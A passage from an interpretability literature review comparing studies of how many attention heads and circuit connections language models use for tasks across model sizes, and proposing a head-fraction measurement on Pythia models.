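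In Pythia, circuits grow while ablation counts stay steady because the two are different measures, and Yin and Steinhardt's two results differ for the same reason. The choice of measure probably also explains part of the difference between Tigges and colleagues, who kept 80% of performance with a small percentage of a model's connections, and Stöhr and colleagues, who had to keep most of the heads. A few percent of the connections can still involve many heads. The two studies also replaced the rest of the model with different activations.

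Todd and colleagues and Yin and Steinhardt used nearly the same measure, so something else must explain why their results differ. Their model sizes barely overlap, and the downward trend is based on a few models, while the flat trend comes from models with large differences in head dimension. The disagreement between Stöhr and colleagues and the head-dimension study is harder to resolve because the studies differ in both measure and models. One counts heads by ablation and the other by attention, and one compares unrelated models while the other compares models trained to differ only in their heads.

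None of these studies measures how the fraction of heads that a task needs changes with model size within one family. This would take little extra work for the Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B, because Tigges and colleagues have already found the circuits in those models. Using only the final checkpoint, dividing the number of heads in each circuit by the number in the model would show whether the fraction rises or falls.
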